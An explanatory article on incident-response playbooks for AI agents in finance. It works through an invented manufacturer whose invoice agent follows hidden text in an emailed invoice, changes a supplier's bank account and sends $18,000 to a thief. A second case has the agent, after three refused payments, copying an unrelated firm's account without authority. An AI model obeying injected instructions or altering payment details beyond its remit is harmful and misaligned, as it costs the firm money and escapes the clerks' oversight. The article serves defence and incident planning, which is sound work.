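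Drills range from a conversation to a simulated attack. In-Q-Tel's drills last 60 minutes. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for spotting deepfakes while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. Brennen's slides give no results or timings. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, took four hours, and the agency and companies mainly learned whom to call at each other's organizations, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A contact list is useful, but a company can write one without an exercise.

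SimSpace argues that no discussion prepares a team for a serious breach. It has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells an alternative to discussions, but CoSAI also calls for technical drills that measure response times, in addition to its quarterly discussions. Four one-hour discussions with eight people and two four-hour drills with four people would take 64 staff hours a year.

In the technical drill, staff pause a copy of the real agent and record how long they take to open the alert, halt the agent, freeze the payments and list everything the agent did. Three quarters of WanAware's respondents did not expect the last step to be quick. For the discussions, the SANS Institute suggests a scenario with two serious incidents in one week, or one in which a vendor's test breaks into the company's own systems.

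### A worked playbook for a hostile invoice

Alder Pumps, an invented manufacturer, uses an agent that reads emailed invoices, matches them to purchase orders and schedules payments, which go out at noon and four o'clock. To save the clerks time, Alder also lets the agent update the supplier register.

At 11.40 on a Tuesday, the agent opens an invoice in the name of a real supplier, Corrin Castings. Hidden text gives a new bank account and asks the agent not to mention it. The agent enters the new account in the supplier register, and the noon payment run sends $18,000 to a thief. Two more payments to Corrin, worth $62,000, are due at four. A separate program has raised an alert about the change, and the analyst on duty opens it at 12.07.

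| Step | What staff do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert reports that the agent has changed bank details without a clerk's confirmation. A call from an unpaid supplier or from the bank starts the same playbook. | The analyst on duty opens the incident. |
| First ten minutes | The analyst suspends the agent so that its context survives, and phones the finance manager. The manager asks the bank to recall the $18,000 while the analyst freezes the payment queue and stops automatic log deletion. | The analyst acts without asking anyone. |
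| Severity | High, because money has left. Medium would apply if none had, and critical if the losses passed $100,000 or other companies lost money. | The incident lead sets the level and phones the CISO for "high" or above. |
| Containment | The analyst revokes the agent's tokens and pauses the purchasing agent, which reads the same notes. A clerk restores Corrin's old details and phones all 14 suppliers whose details the agent changed in the past 90 days. | The head of finance decides how long other payments can wait. |
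| Evidence | An engineer copies the email, context, memory, tool calls, model version and register history. | The incident lead decides when the copies are complete and clean-up can start. |
| Cause | The engineer reruns the saved context on simulated systems, 50 times with the hidden text and 50 times without. | The incident lead classes the case as an attack or an uninstructed action. |
| Clean-up | Staff remove the email from every mailbox and the document index, delete notes that came from it, and replace any password the agent read. The agent loses the right to edit bank details. | The head of finance approves the loss of that right. |
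| Test before restart | The engineer replays the agent's recorded calls, and the register must refuse the change. The agent then processes 300 hostile invoices in varied wording without a bad payment. | The CISO confirms that the limits work, and the head of finance accepts the remaining risk in writing. |
| Notifications | The bank hears at once and Corrin the same day, followed by the police, the insurer and the agent's vendor. The data protection authority may need a report if the stolen or altered data is personal. | The company's lawyer decides who else must know, and by when. |

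The analyst pauses the agent before knowing what happened because a mistaken pause does little harm. At 120 invoices in an eight-hour day, an hour's pause delays 15 invoices, while letting the agent run could send the thief the $62,000 in the queue.

The clerk should take phone numbers from signed contracts, since the agent may have copied a false one from the invoice into the register.

Suppose the agent changes the bank details in 31 of the 50 reruns with the hidden text and in none of the 50 without it. By the rule of three, the rate without the text is probably below 6%, so the text is almost certainly the cause. Alder accepts a 1% limit when a clerk phones before the first payment to a new account, and by the same rule, testing that limit takes 300 invoices. It was not making these calls on that Tuesday and has to introduce them before restarting the agent. For the first week after the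 restart, the agent only drafts payments.

### The same alert with no attacker

Now suppose the invoice is genuine. Corrin Castings has moved to another bank, and its old bank rejects the payment three times. The agent has no simple way to pass the problem to a clerk. It searches the register, finds an unrelated company, Corrin Coatings, and copies its account number, so $18,000 goes to the wrong firm at noon.

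The alert, the severity, the evidence to copy and the analyst's actions in the first ten minutes stay the same. The other five steps change.

| Step | Hostile invoice | No attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Search other mailboxes for the same text | Look for other agents with the same model that can edit records, and pause them |
| Cause | The change stops when the engineer removes the hidden text | No passage accounts for the change, and the log shows three refused payments just before it |
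| Clean-up | Delete the hostile text and the notes that came from it | Delete any note in which the agent saved the wrong account, and give it a way to pass blocked invoices to a clerk |
| Test before restart | Hostile invoices in varied wording | Closed accounts, missing purchase orders and suppliers with similar names |
| Notifications | Police and the real supplier | Corrin Coatings, which can return the money, and Corrin Castings, which is still waiting for it |

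Alder should tell the agent's vendor about both cases. In the second, the agent probably broke an implicit limit, since few companies would let anyone change a supplier's bank details without hearing from the supplier. That would make it a control incident under the October definitions, and Alder could report it voluntarily to NIST and the NSA. According to National Law Review, the agencies want such reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them.

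The finance department may also take over the case once the engineer has ruled out an attack, because it owns the agent and is better placed to repair the process. The security team should keep the case until finance accepts it in writing, so that neither drops it.

One playbook can therefore cover both versions if it postpones the question of an attacker until the money is safe.

### Cost, approvals and lost usefulness

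A firm with twenty employees and no security team can't do all of this, but it can remove the agent's right to edit bank details, have the bank require a second person's approval for new payees, and write down who may switch the agent off. These steps take perhaps half a day. The firm can then skip most of the testing, because no wording in an invoice can restore a permission the agent has lost. The Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre offers a short guide on what to log and how to contain an incident.

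Some firms will be better off giving up the agent. In one survey, 81% of respondents said their agents took more time to audit manually than they were meant to save, according to Developments Today's *The agent boom is becoming a management problem*. The figure deserves some suspicion because Rubrik, a data security vendor, ran the survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. A small firm can easily check its own case. If the agent saves four minutes on each of 30 invoices a day, checking its work has to take less than two hours a day.

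A company should ask clerks to approve only rare and risky changes, so that they don't start approving requests without reading them. Alder's agent changed bank details only 14 times in 90 days, so a ten-minute phone call for each change would take under two and a half hours a quarter. Slankamenac similarly argues for reserving human judgement for important decisions. The company can check whether approvers are still reading requests by occasionally sending them a forged one.

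Sorting approval requests by their consequences is one way to speed up approvals while improving control. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

Cutting permissions has drawbacks too. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that about two thirds of the organisations in EMA's survey had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. Nandakumara says companies put off the cuts because they don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, and that they rarely follow through on their plan to lock the agent down once they understand it better.

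Cutting an agent's permissions may disrupt less work than managers fear. ITPro cites research by the security firm Cyera, which found that people in companies never use 96% of the permissions they hold. An agent that inherits an employee's account gets all of that employee's permissions. A CISO could log which permissions the agent uses over 30 days, remove the rest, and promise to restore any of them within a day. That promise matters as much as the cuts, because a 30-day log will miss rare but legitimate work, such as closing the books at year's end.

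### The CISO's own liability

In a 2026 Splunk survey cited by an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. According to the article, 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance. Yet only 15% of WitnessAI's respondents named the CISO or the security department as primarily responsible for managing AI risk, while 30% named the head of IT. A CISO may therefore be held responsible for an agent that someone else chose.

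Since January 2026, according to the article, California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a legal defense. That makes it harder for a company to blame the agent, but it doesn't by itself make the CISO personally liable. No court has yet decided a major lawsuit over executives' liability for what an agent did.

Nandakumara would make the business manager who approved the agent responsible for its results, and the CISO responsible for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. Financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. For Alder's agent, the head of finance would sign off on the tolerable loss, and the CISO would sign off on the limits on the register and the payment queue.

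Such documents can also be used against the people who sign them. A written warning protects a CISO who sent it, but a claimant's lawyer will want to use it in court against a CISO who received it and did nothing. National Law Review suggests putting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, can apply. The CISO should also check the company's insurance, because some policies' exclusions for known risks leave AI claims uncovered.

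If no business manager will formally take responsibility for an agent, the CISO has good reason to remove its ability to act. Nandakumara would go further and keep the agent out of production.
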